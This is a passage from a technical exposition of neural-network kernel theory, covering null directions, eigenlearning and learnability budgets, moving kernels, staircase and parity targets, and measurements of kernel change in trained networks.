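Basri and colleagues give an example of such a fit. They used 51 samples of cos 3φ on the circle to train a two-layer ReLU network with 2,000 hidden units and no biases, for which cos 3φ is a null direction. They trained only the second layer and kept the first at its random starting weights. The network fit all 51 points exactly using even frequencies, but between the points its output was far from the target.

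If the points are evenly spaced, we can work out the fit in the infinite-width limit. At 51 evenly spaced angles, 51φ is always a multiple of 2π, so cos 48φ and cos 54φ take the same values as cos 3φ. The network can't produce frequency 3, but it can produce 48 and 54. The fit that needs the least parameter movement is about

0.61 cos 48φ + 0.38 cos 54φ

plus about 0.01 of still higher even frequencies. Its test error is 1.51 times the energy of the target, so always predicting zero would be better.

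The fit swings because it is an even function, with equal values at x and −x, while cos 3φ has opposite values there. Because 51 is odd, the point opposite each sample lies midway between two other samples. At every such midpoint, the network's output is exactly minus the target.

With 50 evenly spaced points, each sample has another sample opposite it with the opposite label. No sum of a linear function and an even function can fit these labels, so G has a zero eigenvalue and some training error remains. With one extra point, the model fits every training label but is wrong almost everywhere else, and the training error no longer shows the failure.

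Gradient flow also reaches the fit very slowly. If the first layer trains instead, the eigenvalue of G/N for the samples of cos 3φ is about 1/(4N²) when N is odd. For 51 points this is 0.000097, and the training error falls to 5% of its starting size only at about t = 31,000, compared with 391 for cos 4φ. For 1,001 points it takes until about t = 12 million. As N grows, the eigenvalue goes to zero, the operator's eigenvalue for cos 3φ.

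This also resolves an apparent contradiction in Basri and colleagues' paper, which reports both the perfect fit to 51 points and networks that could not fit their training data at odd frequencies. The failed runs on the circle had 1,001 points and only 1,800 steps, or about t = 18,000 if each step used all the points and the summed loss in their theory. Training for that long removes only about half a percent of the error.

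### When a finite network follows the population modes

Before a network starts fitting the accidents of its sample, it may behave as though it were training on the whole distribution. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, proved the bounds behind Montúfar's later summary, on how far a real network's residual can stray from the ideal solution e^(−Tt)Δ₀. They start from an exact formula:

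Δ_t = e^(−Tt)Δ₀ + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−T(t−s))(T − T_(N,s))Δ_s ds

Here T is the operator of the infinitely wide network, and T_(N,s) is the operator that uses the N samples and the finite network's kernel at time s. At each time s, the difference between the two operators adds a small error to the residual. The factor e^(−T(t−s)) then shrinks that error, fastest along the modes with large eigenvalues, so the bound is tightest for those modes.

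The operators differ for two reasons. First, the kernel differs from its infinite-width limit and changes during training, but a large width keeps both effects small. Second, the training data is a finite sample, and a large N keeps the sampling error small. An earlier version of the theorem required N to be much larger than the number of parameters P. The newer proof replaces P with the number of eigenvalues of J*J above a certain threshold, which is far smaller because most of the eigenvalues are tiny. The width and the number of samples can then grow in proportion to each other, whereas most earlier proofs needed the width to grow as a power of N.

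The theorem covers deep networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, but not ReLU activations or noisy labels. Bowman and Montúfar also note evidence that the kernel adapts to the target later in training, which their method can't describe.

The theorem guarantees a squared error below ε in the modes with eigenvalue at least λ when N is of order λ⁻⁶ε⁻² and the width is of order λ⁻⁸ε⁻², ignoring logarithms and constants. For λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁴ samples, so the theorem is best read as a proof that the population modes govern early training, rather than as a guide to how much data to collect.

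### Learnability

We have a much sharper, though less rigorous, answer for the end of training with a fixed kernel. Gradient flow starting from zero output converges to the ridgeless kernel regression solution, the function that fits the samples with the least parameter movement. Kernel ridge regression minimizes the sum of squared training errors plus a penalty of r times the squared distance that the parameters move.

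*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) measures success on a unit-length target by its learnability, which is the target's inner product with the function that training produces. A mode's learnability lies between 0 and 1. Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal unit-length targets add up to exactly N for any kernel.

The proof for the modes is short. Trained on φᵢ as the target, ridgeless regression produces

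f̂ᵢ(x) = Σₙ Σₘ K(x,xₙ)(G⁻¹)ₙₘφᵢ(xₘ)

The inner product of φᵢ with K(·,xₙ) is λᵢφᵢ(xₙ), so the learnability of φᵢ is

Σₙ Σₘ λᵢφᵢ(xₙ)(G⁻¹)ₙₘφᵢ(xₘ)

Summing over i turns λᵢφᵢ(xₙ)φᵢ(xₘ) into K(xₙ,xₘ), so the learnabilities add up to the trace of GG⁻¹, which is N. A null mode has λᵢ = 0, so its learnability is zero for every sample.

So N samples give a kernel a fixed budget to divide among the modes. A different kernel can divide the budget differently but can't enlarge it, and no kernel does well on every target. Simon and colleagues estimate that on average mode i receives

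Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

The number κ is the same for all modes, and the budget determines it:

N = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + r/κ

Modes with eigenvalues far above κ are almost fully learned, and those far below it hardly at all. If the target has coefficients cᵢ and the labels have noise of variance σ², the average test error on equally noisy labels is

E₀ · (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²cᵢ² + σ²), where E₀ = N/(N − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

The sum is the error of the average prediction. The factor E₀ is always above 1 and accounts for how predictions vary across training sets.

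Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, had already given two derivations of an equivalent formula, mode by mode, for noise-free labels. The first adds samples one at a time and replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of the averages. The second uses the replica method from statistical physics. Simon and colleagues instead assume that the values of the modes at random inputs behave like independent Gaussian variables. None of these derivations is a proof, so support for the formula has to come from experiments.

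### Twenty samples and 111 modes

Suppose a kernel has one mode with eigenvalue 1, ten with eigenvalue 0.1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01. Each group adds up to 1. Without a ridge penalty, the equation for κ becomes

1/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.1 + κ) + 1/(0.01 + κ) = N

For N = 20 the solution is κ ≈ 0.067. The learnabilities are 0.94 for the first mode, 0.60 for each of the next ten and 0.13 for each of the remaining hundred. The hundred slow modes together take up 13 of the 20 units, although the kernel learns none of them well.

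The table gives the predicted test error when the target is a single mode of unit length. Predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Samples | κ | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.1 | Eigenvalue 0.01 | Null mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.415 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.23 | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.0004 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 10.2 |

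With 20 samples, a null target gives an error of 1.45, of which 1 is the target's energy and 0.45 is the energy of the function fitted through the samples with the kernel. In the formula, a null component of the target has the same effect as label noise of equal energy, because its values at the samples look unrelated to every learnable mode.

For a null target, adding data increases the error until N reaches 111, the number of modes. Near N = 111, G is almost singular, so fitting the labels exactly takes very large coefficients. Above 111, the kernel can no longer fit arbitrary labels, and the predicted error is N/(N − 111), which is 2 at N = 222 and falls towards 1 as N grows. The peak in error near N = 111 is an example of double descent.

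The slow modes also start by getting worse. Simon and colleagues show that without a ridge penalty, the first samples raise the error of any mode whose eigenvalue is below

Σλᵢ²/(2Σλᵢ)

In this example the threshold is 0.185, so only the first mode improves from the first sample. The kernel wrongly fits the signal from the other modes with modes it learns more easily. Unlike double descent, this can happen with any spectrum.

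For a kernel with infinitely many modes, the harm from a null target does not necessarily disappear as the number of samples N grows. With random points on the circle and the bias-free ReLU kernel, whose eigenvalues fall as 1/k², the formula gives an error of about 2N/(N − 2) times the target's energy. This factor is 2.1 for 50 samples and approaches 2 as N grows. This agrees with the simulations of Ju and colleagues, in which the error on null frequencies stayed above that of predicting zero.

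### Samples, dimensions and parity

On a sphere in d dimensions, the roughly d^k/k! harmonics of degree k all have the same learnability, so the budget implies that learning them takes at least about d^k/k! samples. Consistent with this, Bordelon and colleagues found that in high dimensions, a kernel given on the order of d^ℓ samples has learned the degrees below ℓ, has partly learned degree ℓ and has not begun to learn higher degrees.

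Parity is the extreme case. For d bits with d odd, Simon and colleagues consider rotation-invariant kernels, such as the NTK of a fully connected network. Parity then has the smallest learnability among 2^(d−1) modes, so its share is at most N/2^(d−1), and its test error is at least

(1 − N/2^(d−1))²

For 31 bits and a million samples, the error is at least 0.998. Halving it requires at least 314 million samples. At any realistic sample size, parity behaves like a null direction here, even if it has a positive eigenvalue.

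### Stopping early

A ridge penalty uses part of the budget to limit overfitting. With N = 20 and r = 1 in the example above, κ rises to 0.13. The error on a null target falls from 1.45 to 1.19, but the error on each mode with eigenvalue 0.1 rises from 0.23 to 0.38.

Stopping gradient flow at time t has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty of r = N/t. For power-law spectra, Simon and colleagues identify two regimes, on either side of t ≈ 1/κ₀, where κ₀ is the value of κ without a penalty. When t is much smaller than this, κ is close to 1/t, the training and test errors are nearly equal, and more samples make little difference. When t is much larger, κ stays near κ₀ and only more samples help. In the example, the change would come at about t = 15.

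They use this to explain the "deep bootstrap", the earlier observation that networks trained for a given number of steps perform almost equally well whatever the size of the training set, unless the set is so small that they have already fitted it. The error curves of a residual network on CIFAR-10 had the same shape as those of kernel regression on two-class MNIST, and for the kernel the change came at about the predicted time. Because the two tasks differ, the comparison supports only the qualitative explanation.

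### How far to trust the formula

Simon and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with results from kernel regression and from trained networks with four hidden layers of width 500. The predictions were close on all the tasks, which were synthetic functions on circles, spheres and bit strings, and two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment they stayed close down to a width of 20. In a toy problem with ten possible inputs, the learnabilities summed to N exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks. Bordelon and colleagues also found close agreement on synthetic data and MNIST.

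Those predictions need the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which one normally estimates from a large sample. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* aims to avoid this estimation by using its approximate Hermite modes. A successful prediction of this kind tests the approximations for the spectrum and the error together.

The formula gives an average, and a particular training set can give a much worse result. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) studies this for linear regression. Without a ridge penalty, the test error depends on 1/u for the eigenvalues u of the sample covariance matrix, so a single eigenvalue near zero can make the error very large. With a fixed penalty, the functions of u that replace 1/u stay bounded.

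The Gaussian assumption can also fail. If we fit a straight line to the parabola at two random inputs in [−1,1], the average test error is 8/15, six times the energy of the parabola's null part. The formula gives infinity because N equals the number of modes. It treats the null part as independent noise, so two nearby inputs could have very different labels, and the line through them would be steep. But x² − 1/3 is smooth, so nearby inputs have similar labels. Treating null components as noise is therefore safest when there are many modes and the inputs are spread over many dimensions.

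### The rank gap

Errors outside the range of the training data are a different problem, although Guo and colleagues present one as an illustration of their null-space theorem. They train a network of six ReLU units,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx − bᵢ)

on the target 2x + 1, at 100 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1.98. They set every wᵢ to 1, so unit i switches on at x = bᵢ. In one run all six thresholds start at 1. In the other, five start at 1 and the sixth starts at 2, so the sixth unit is off at every training input and its parameters never receive a gradient.

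Guo and colleagues then compare the rank of the matrix of parameter gradients at the training inputs with its rank after adding the test inputs. In the first run, the two ranks are equal and the test loss falls steadily. In the second, the test inputs above 2 activate the sixth unit, the rank rises, and the test loss stays higher. They attribute the higher test loss to directions in the null space of T.

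However, the sixth unit's derivative functions are not in that null space in any useful sense. If ρ covers only [0,1.98], these functions are zero wherever inputs occur, so they are the zero function in L²(ρ). They contribute nothing to the generalisation error in the theorem, which is an average over the same ρ. If ρ is instead uniform on [0,3], the derivative with respect to a₆ is max(0, x − 2), which has energy 1/9. It then belongs to the tangent span, and gradient flow on the population loss could use it. The problem is that the training and test inputs come from different distributions, not that the direction is null under either one.

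A rank gap is also neither necessary nor sufficient for poor extrapolation. Suppose all the thresholds lie inside the training range, so there is no gap, but the target is x² instead of 2x + 1. The network is a straight line beyond its last threshold, so it moves away from the parabola however well it fits the training data. The first run extrapolates well because its target is also a straight line. If a₆ starts at zero in the second run, the derivative with respect to a₆ still creates a gap above x = 2, but the sixth unit adds nothing to the output, so it doesn't worsen extrapolation.

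In networks with more parameters than samples, the rank gap hardly distinguishes familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Each new input usually raises the rank until the rank reaches the functional dimension, which can be nearly 1.8 million for the earlier network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. After training that network on 60,000 images, almost any new image would add a direction, even a correctly classified image from the same distribution.

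It is more informative to measure how far the new gradient lies outside the span of the training gradients. With a fixed kernel and N samples, let k(x) be the vector of kernel values K(x,xₙ). The squared distance is

d(x)² = K(x,x) − k(x)ᵀG⁻¹k(x)

Suppose a parameter change v would produce the target exactly. Ridgeless training finds the projection of v onto the span of the training gradients. The rest of v is orthogonal to that span, so only the part of the gradient at a new input x that lies outside the span contributes to the error there. The error at x is therefore at most ‖v‖d(x).

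For a straight line trained only at x = 1, d(x) is |x − 1|/√2, which is 0.07 at x = 1.1 and 1.41 at x = −1. Adding either input to the training set would raise the rank of the Gram matrix from one to two, but the existing training data almost covers the first input and does not cover the second at all.

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues uses the size of the kernel values in this way, and it is more convincing. They trained a classifier on handwritten MNIST digits and tested it on a small set of printed ones. It recognised the printed digits 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well, and 6, 7 and 9 poorly. Accuracy was higher for digits with larger normalised kernel values between their printed and handwritten versions.

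## When the kernel moves, null directions can become learnable

The predictions so far about learning speeds and sample sizes assume a fixed kernel. In feature learning, the kernel changes substantially, and a direction that is null or learned very slowly at the start can later be learned quickly. A two-parameter model shows how large this effect can be.

### A product of two weights

Take the model f = abx, with target x and inputs scaled so that E[x²] = 1. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are bx and ax, so the kernel is

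K(x,x') = (a² + b²)xx'

and x is a mode with eigenvalue a² + b². At a = b = 0 the kernel is zero. Every function is then in the momentary null space, and gradient flow never leaves this point.

Now start from a = b = 0.01 instead. The fraction of the target that the model has fitted is p = ab, and under gradient flow it obeys

dp/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − p)

The two weights stay equal, so a² + b² = 2p and the eigenvalue grows with the fit. If we freeze the kernel at the start, a² + b² stays at 0.0002.

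| Time | Eigenvalue | Fitted, moving kernel | Fitted, frozen kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2.3 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.06% |
| 4.6 | 1 | 50% | 0.10% |
| 6.9 | 1.98 | 99% | 0.15% |

With the frozen kernel, the fit reaches half the target at about t = 3,500. With the true, moving kernel, the fit grows early in training at a rate proportional to its size, doubling every 0.35 units of time. Making both starting weights 100 times smaller therefore only doubles the time to half the target, from 4.6 to 9.2, whereas it multiplies the frozen kernel's time by 10,000, to about 35 million.

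How much the kernel moves also depends on the starting point. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so from a = 10 and b = 0 the eigenvalue only rises from 100 to 100.02. This is called lazy training, and the kernel frozen at its starting value predicts how it proceeds almost perfectly.

Kernel movement can also make a learnable direction unlearnable. From a = 0.01 and b = −0.01, both weights shrink to zero and the kernel vanishes before the model has learned anything. This happens only when the weights are exactly opposite. With b = −0.0099 instead, the model reaches half the target at about t = 9.9.

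### A tangent span that turns

The model abx can only produce multiples of x, so its kernel grows or shrinks but never turns. For a kernel that turns, let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and take the one-parameter model

f = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂

The functions the model can express form a circle. Its derivative with respect to θ, −sin θ · x₁ + cos θ · x₂, is tangent to that circle.

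At θ = 0 with target x₂, the residual is x₂ − x₁ and the derivative is x₂, so the −x₁ part of the residual is null. With a frozen kernel, the model can only move along the line x₁ + s·x₂, so it ends at x₁ + x₂ with half the original error energy remaining. The true flow follows dθ/dt = cos θ and turns the model through 90 degrees. The tangent turns too and gains an x₁ component as soon as θ leaves zero, so the model converges to the target. By t = 3, the error energy has fallen from 2 to 0.01, compared with 1.002 for the frozen kernel.

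The same holds for larger models. With a fixed kernel, training can only reach the starting function plus linear combinations of its parameter derivatives at the start. When the kernel moves, training follows a curved set of functions, and the span of the derivatives, called the tangent space, can change at every step. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) use this picture in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* to contrast lazy training, where the tangent spaces keep roughly the same orientation, with ordinary training, where their orientation changes.

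Directions in the permanent null space remain unlearnable however the kernel moves, but for most architectures that space is trivial. In practice, learning the target then depends on whether the kernel turns towards it within a feasible training time.

### What fixed kernels miss

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved how much a two-layer network loses if its kernel stays at its random starting value. They studied the linearised network on inputs uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, first with unlimited data and limited width, then with unlimited width and limited data. The table shows the highest polynomial degree that the model can fit when d is large and the limited quantity, width or number of samples, is well inside the given range.

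| What is limited | Between d and d² | Between d² and d³ |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, training the output weights | 1 | 2 |
| Neurons, training the linearised first layer | 2 | 3 |
| Samples, for any rotation-invariant kernel | 1 | 2 |

The linearised first layer reaches one degree higher only because each neuron has d first-layer weights but only one output weight. With equal numbers of parameters, the two versions do equally well.

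The result in the last row proves the sample scaling that the learnability budget suggested. It applies to each individual target, whereas many earlier bounds applied only to the worst target in a class. For example, such a kernel needs about d³ samples, or a million when d = 100, to do better than predicting zero on x₁³ − 3x₁.

In simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, the linearised first layer did no better than predicting zero on a sum of such cubic terms. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an ordinary two-layer network with about d neurons can approximate this target well. They pointed each neuron along a single coordinate, which requires knowing the target, so their result does not establish whether training would find such a network.

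One example does include training, with a single neuron σ(w·x) of unknown direction w as the target. Earlier work had proved that, under technical conditions on σ, gradient descent on a one-neuron network learns this target from somewhat more than d log d samples. If σ is not a polynomial, a rotation-invariant kernel given d^k samples, for any fixed k, misses part of the target however large d is.

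The part of the target that the kernel misses may be small. For the S-shaped function σ(z) = erf(z/√2), a linear function of the inputs captures 95.5% of the target's energy in high dimensions. A kernel with more than d but fewer than d³ samples misses the other 4.5%, and with nearly d⁵ samples it still misses 0.5%. Training the neuron therefore helps little if an error of 5% is acceptable, but it helps greatly if the error must be 0.1%. The comparison also favours the trained network because it has exactly the same form as the target.

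### Staircases

A moving kernel has a larger advantage when learning one part of a target makes the next part visible. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets that depend on three unknown bits out of d, where each bit is 1 or −1 at random:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

Any method that combines fixed features, including any fixed kernel, needs on the order of d³ samples to learn either target. A two-layer network in the mean-field regime, whose kernel keeps changing during training, can learn the second target from on the order of d samples, but not the first.

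We can see why by following one hidden unit σ(w·x). Fix its output weight at 1, and suppose its incoming weights start at zero. While the network's output is still small, the residual is close to the target f*, so each weight changes at the speed

dwᵢ/dt ≈ E[f*(x)σ'(w·x)xᵢ]

For simplicity, let all the derivatives of σ at zero equal 1, as they do for σ(z) = eᶻ. For the staircase target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the weights on the three relevant bits grow in turn:

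- At the start σ' is constant, so only the term z₁ has any effect, and w₁ ≈ t.
- Once w₁ is nonzero, σ' varies with z₁. The term z₁z₂ then pushes w₂ at a speed of about w₁, which gives w₂ ≈ t²/2.
- The term z₁z₂z₃ pushes w₃ at a speed of about w₁w₂, which gives w₃ ≈ t⁴/8.

For the target z₁z₂z₃ alone, the speed of each weight is the product of the other two weights, so all three stay at zero. With only the first step added, the target is z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ and w₁ grows, but w₂ and w₃ stay at zero because each can start growing only once the other is nonzero.

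In the proof, null directions become learnable. Abbe and colleagues train the first layer briefly and then train only the output weights. Before the first phase, every hidden unit has the same output for every input, so the output layer's kernel has one mode, the constant, and every other function is null. During the first phase, units with different output weights develop different incoming weights. Afterwards, the kernel has a positive eigenvalue for every mode on the relevant bits, so the second phase reduces the error exponentially.

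Abbe and colleagues identify a condition called the merged-staircase property. A target has this property if we can order its terms so that each one adds at most one new bit. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃ has it, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ adds two new bits wherever it is placed. They proved that the property is necessary for learning from on the order of d samples in their setting, and nearly sufficient. The exceptions come from symmetry. For z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, the idealised training treats bits 1 and 2 identically, and bits 3 and 4 too, so it can't separate z₁z₃ from z₂z₃. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the problem.

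These results assume that the number of relevant bits is fixed and that every step uses new examples. The sufficiency proof for general staircases also uses an artificial activation function, but for the simple chain z₁ + z₁z₂ + …, many smooth activations work. In a simulation with 100 bits and 100 hidden units, the network learned the terms of a four-step chain in order of degree, and its error closely matched the prediction of the infinite-dimensional theory.

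### Larger leaps

In a real network the relevant weights start at about 1/√d instead of zero, so a target without a staircase is slow but possible to learn. Suppose the target is a product of k bits and the k relevant weights all equal w. By the same approximation, each weight grows at a speed of about w^(k−1). For k = 2 this growth is exponential, as in abx. With d = 10,000, the weights start at 0.01 and reach order 1 in a time of about 4.6 for k = 2 and about 5,000 for k = 4.

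SGD on single examples needs even more steps than this suggests, because its learning rate must be small enough for the noise to average out. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, relate the number of steps to the target's leap, which is the largest number of new bits that any term brings in when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d if L = 1, up to logarithmic factors.

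By this rule, z₁z₂z₃z₄ takes on the order of d³ steps, or a million for d = 100. Adding the term z₁z₂ reduces the leap from 4 to 2 and the number of steps to the order of d, because training can learn z₁z₂ first and then pick up the other two coordinates. With a fixed kernel, the added term would not make the four-bit term any easier to learn.

In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units was trained on a function of d = 100 bits with terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14. The error stayed almost flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next term. A fixed kernel would need on the order of d¹⁴ samples to learn the same function.

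Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with smooth activations, training one layer at a time and constraining the steps. Their proof covers stage-by-stage learning only when the leaps grow during training. They expect reusing examples to reduce the number of samples needed, which would make the conjectured step count a poor guide to the amount of data.

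*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) still describes learnability in terms of the staircase properties. It also cites the information exponent, which is the degree of the target's first nonzero Hermite coefficient. For Gaussian inputs, this exponent governs how many samples training needs.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a similar idea in a task built from a chain of parities. Learning a parity of three bits in a sequence of length L should take about L² steps, but in this task the form of the answer reveals one of the three bits, and the remaining problem takes only about L samples. The intermediate working that let Bai and colleagues' transformer learn multiplication may have had the same effect, although these theorems don't cover transformers.

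### Initial alignment

The gradient at the start still has to carry some information about the target. *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* measures this by averaging, for each neuron, the squared inner product of its output with the target over random starting weights. The initial alignment is the largest of these averages over all neurons in the network.

In a two-layer network, each neuron's output is, up to scaling, the derivative of the network's output with respect to that neuron's output weight. Its squared inner product with the target f* is therefore that weight's contribution to ⟨f*, Tf*⟩, the squared gradient at the start of training when the residual is f*. So the alignment measures how strongly the target registers in the starting kernel through the output weight that contributes most. We can estimate it from labelled examples without a formula for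 the target.

The theorem concerns targets whose alignment with a random neuron falls faster than any power of the number of bits n. It proves that training can't learn a padded version of such a target even slightly better than chance, in the sense that the correlation with the target also stays below every power of 1/n. The result has four restrictions:

- The inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, and the target's value is always 1 or −1.
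- The network is fully connected, its size is polynomial in n, and its starting weights are independent and identically distributed.
- Training is noisy gradient descent for a polynomial number of steps. It adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the gradient and clips very large entries.
- The padded target has n^(1+ε) input bits for some ε > 0, and only the original n bits affect its value.

The alignment in the theorem uses a neuron with Gaussian weights and an activation such as ReLU. The trained network can have any activation for which the gradients exist.

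The proof first shows that such a neuron has noticeable alignment with every product of a fixed number of bits. A target with negligible alignment must therefore consist almost entirely of products of many bits. A fully connected network treats all input positions alike, so if it could learn the target, it could also learn every version with the input positions shuffled. The padding makes these versions almost orthogonal to one another, because a random shuffle is unlikely to keep all the bits of a long product among the original positions. For n = 30 and ε = 1, there are 900 positions, and a random shuffle keeps ten given bits among the original 30 with probability below 10⁻¹⁵. An earlier theorem shows that noisy gradient descent can't learn a target drawn from such a nearly orthogonal collection.

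The argument can fail without padding. Shuffling the inputs leaves the product of all n bits unchanged, so there is only one version to learn. The paper conjectures that low alignment makes this function hard to learn too, but it also reports a counterexample. With a cosine activation and an unusual initialization (weights of 1 or −1), gradient descent learns the full product but not its padded version.

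In the experiments, a ReLU network with 100 input bits learned the majority vote. It did not generalise well on a product of three bits or on the sign of a nine-step staircase, whose alignments were about a twentieth of the majority vote's. The alignment of a three-bit product falls only as a power of n, so the theorem does not rule out learning it, and the experiment shows slow learning rather than impossibility. Alignment also tracked accuracy for a convolutional network on three pairs of CIFAR image classes, which is suggestive but a very small sample.

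### Parities

A parity is the product of some subset of n bits. There are 2ⁿ parities, and for uniformly random inputs they form an orthonormal basis of L²(ρ). So if we add up ⟨g, Tg⟩ over all the parities g, we get the sum of the eigenvalues of T, which is E‖∇f‖². The average over parities is therefore

E‖∇f‖²/2ⁿ

This is the average squared length of the part of the gradient that depends on which parity is the target. The rest of the gradient comes from the network's own output and is the same for every parity. For 100 bits and a network with a million parameters, each with a mean squared derivative of 1, the average is about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Adding one bit halves the average, and doubling the number of parameters only makes up for that one bit.

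*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proved that, for this reason, the gradient at any fixed parameters is, with high probability, essentially the same whichever parity is the target. This holds for any architecture. So the kernel may move a great deal during training, but it moves in almost the same way for nearly every target parity, and its movement isn't directed towards the correct one.

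In abx, training succeeded despite a small signal, and the eigenvalue grew 10,000-fold. But abx has only one direction to learn, and with exact gradients even a tiny push in that direction starts the growth. For parities, noise also pushes towards an enormous number of wrong directions. If each gradient entry in the 100-bit example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, finding the signal takes on the order of 10¹⁸ steps, even if we use all the entries together. The direction has a positive eigenvalue, but for any feasible training time it behaves like a null one.

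This can happen even when the loss has no bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies parity in a tree-shaped tensor network, a model that combines small tables of parameters. The parity of all n bits fits in a tree with n − 1 nodes, and no spurious local minimum of minimum norm obstructs learning it. Yet gradient descent can't learn the class of parities in polynomially many steps. The paper describes a point where the model has in effect learned half of the parity. A downhill path leads away from this point, but the loss at first falls only as the distance moved raised to a power of at least n/2. At the zero point of abx, by contrast, the loss falls as the square of the distance.

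*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each noiseless example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and that an algorithm can solve these equations for the hidden subset in polynomial time. Methods that use only approximate averages over the data need either exponentially many averages or exponential precision, so the difficulty comes from averaging over the examples, not from a lack of information in them.

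*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) uses this to show that SGD with small enough batches can learn parities in polynomial time from carefully designed starting weights that do not depend on the target parity. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) therefore overreaches in concluding from the shrinking gradient signal that no gradient-trained network can model parity on moderately long strings.

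Whether a parity can be learned also depends on the number of candidate subsets. There are about 10²⁹ parities of 50 bits out of 100, but only 100 that leave out a single bit. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proved that SGD on a two-layer ReLU network learns parities of nearly all the bits perfectly if the starting weights are random signs. With Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent with limited precision fails on high-degree parities under the correlation loss that the paper studies. When the numbers of included and excluded bits both grow with the total number of bits, training with large batches and limited precision cannot learn the parity from any starting weights.

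Gradient training can learn parities that involve only a few bits, but progress may not show for a long time. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work in which gradient descent gradually strengthens the weights on the relevant bits while the network's performance stays on a plateau. A flat error curve is therefore weak evidence that the target is in the null space, because the kernel may be aligning with the target.

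### How fast real kernels change

Fort and colleagues measured these changes in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared Gram matrices from different times in training using a kernel distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two matrices when each is flattened into a vector. The kernel changed quickly during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then slowly and steadily. A run with a constant learning rate showed the same pattern, so scheduled reductions in the learning rate did not cause it.

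This distance ignores the kernel's overall size. For abx, the distance would stay at zero throughout training, even though the eigenvalue rises from 0.0002 to 2. For the model on the circle, with enough data, it would go from 0 to 1. Fort and colleagues' measurements therefore track changes in the kernel's direction but not in its size, which can also be important.

Their second experiment tested whether the changes are useful. They trained a network normally at first, then froze its kernel by linearising the network and continued training the linearised model. Freezing after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than freezing at the start, so the kernel acquires much of its useful structure very early. Freezing after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs gave about the same error as full training, so later changes to the kernel made little difference to the error.

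Large steps explain only part of a moving kernel's early advantage. When Fort and colleagues continued training the full network at a very low learning rate, it still did better than the linearised one, but only if the switch came in the first few epochs. The random choice of mini-batches in this period also largely determined where training ended up. Two copies of a network that began training on different mini-batches early usually finished in different low-loss regions, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them, whereas copies that separated later finished in the same region. The barrier's height and the kernel's rate of change fell together, but this does not show that either caused the other.

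These measurements are from 2020, but later work gives the same broad picture. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) treats substantial change in the kernel as normal for finite-width networks and calls it the rich regime. Guo and colleagues also assume that practical networks move far from their initial tangent space, and they describe the size and path of this movement as poorly understood.

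Gradient descent selects features from a space that the architecture fixes in advance. For a ReLU network with biases and bounded inputs, this restriction alone rules out almost no target directions, because the permanent null space is trivial. Which directions the network learns therefore depends mostly on the features selected during training.

Some features of the lazy theory still hold when the kernel moves. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then generate new images from pure noise. In the lazy limit, the Gram matrix on the noisy training images has a group of large eigenvalues, whose modes describe the images in general, and a group of small ones, whose modes describe the noise added to particular images.

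The second group appears because training uses each image several times with different noise. When the number of images n is a large, fixed multiple of the dimension d, the model takes about n/d times as long to learn these modes as the general ones. It can therefore generate good new images long before it memorises its training set.

Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups of eigenvalues in finite-width image networks trained on photographs of faces, well beyond the lazy regime. Penalising the small eigenvalues suppressed memorisation in these networks, which is stronger evidence than the matching spectra alone.

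## Measuring the modes of real networks

For most trained networks there is no formula for the modes, so we have to estimate them from a sample of inputs.

### From gradients to modes

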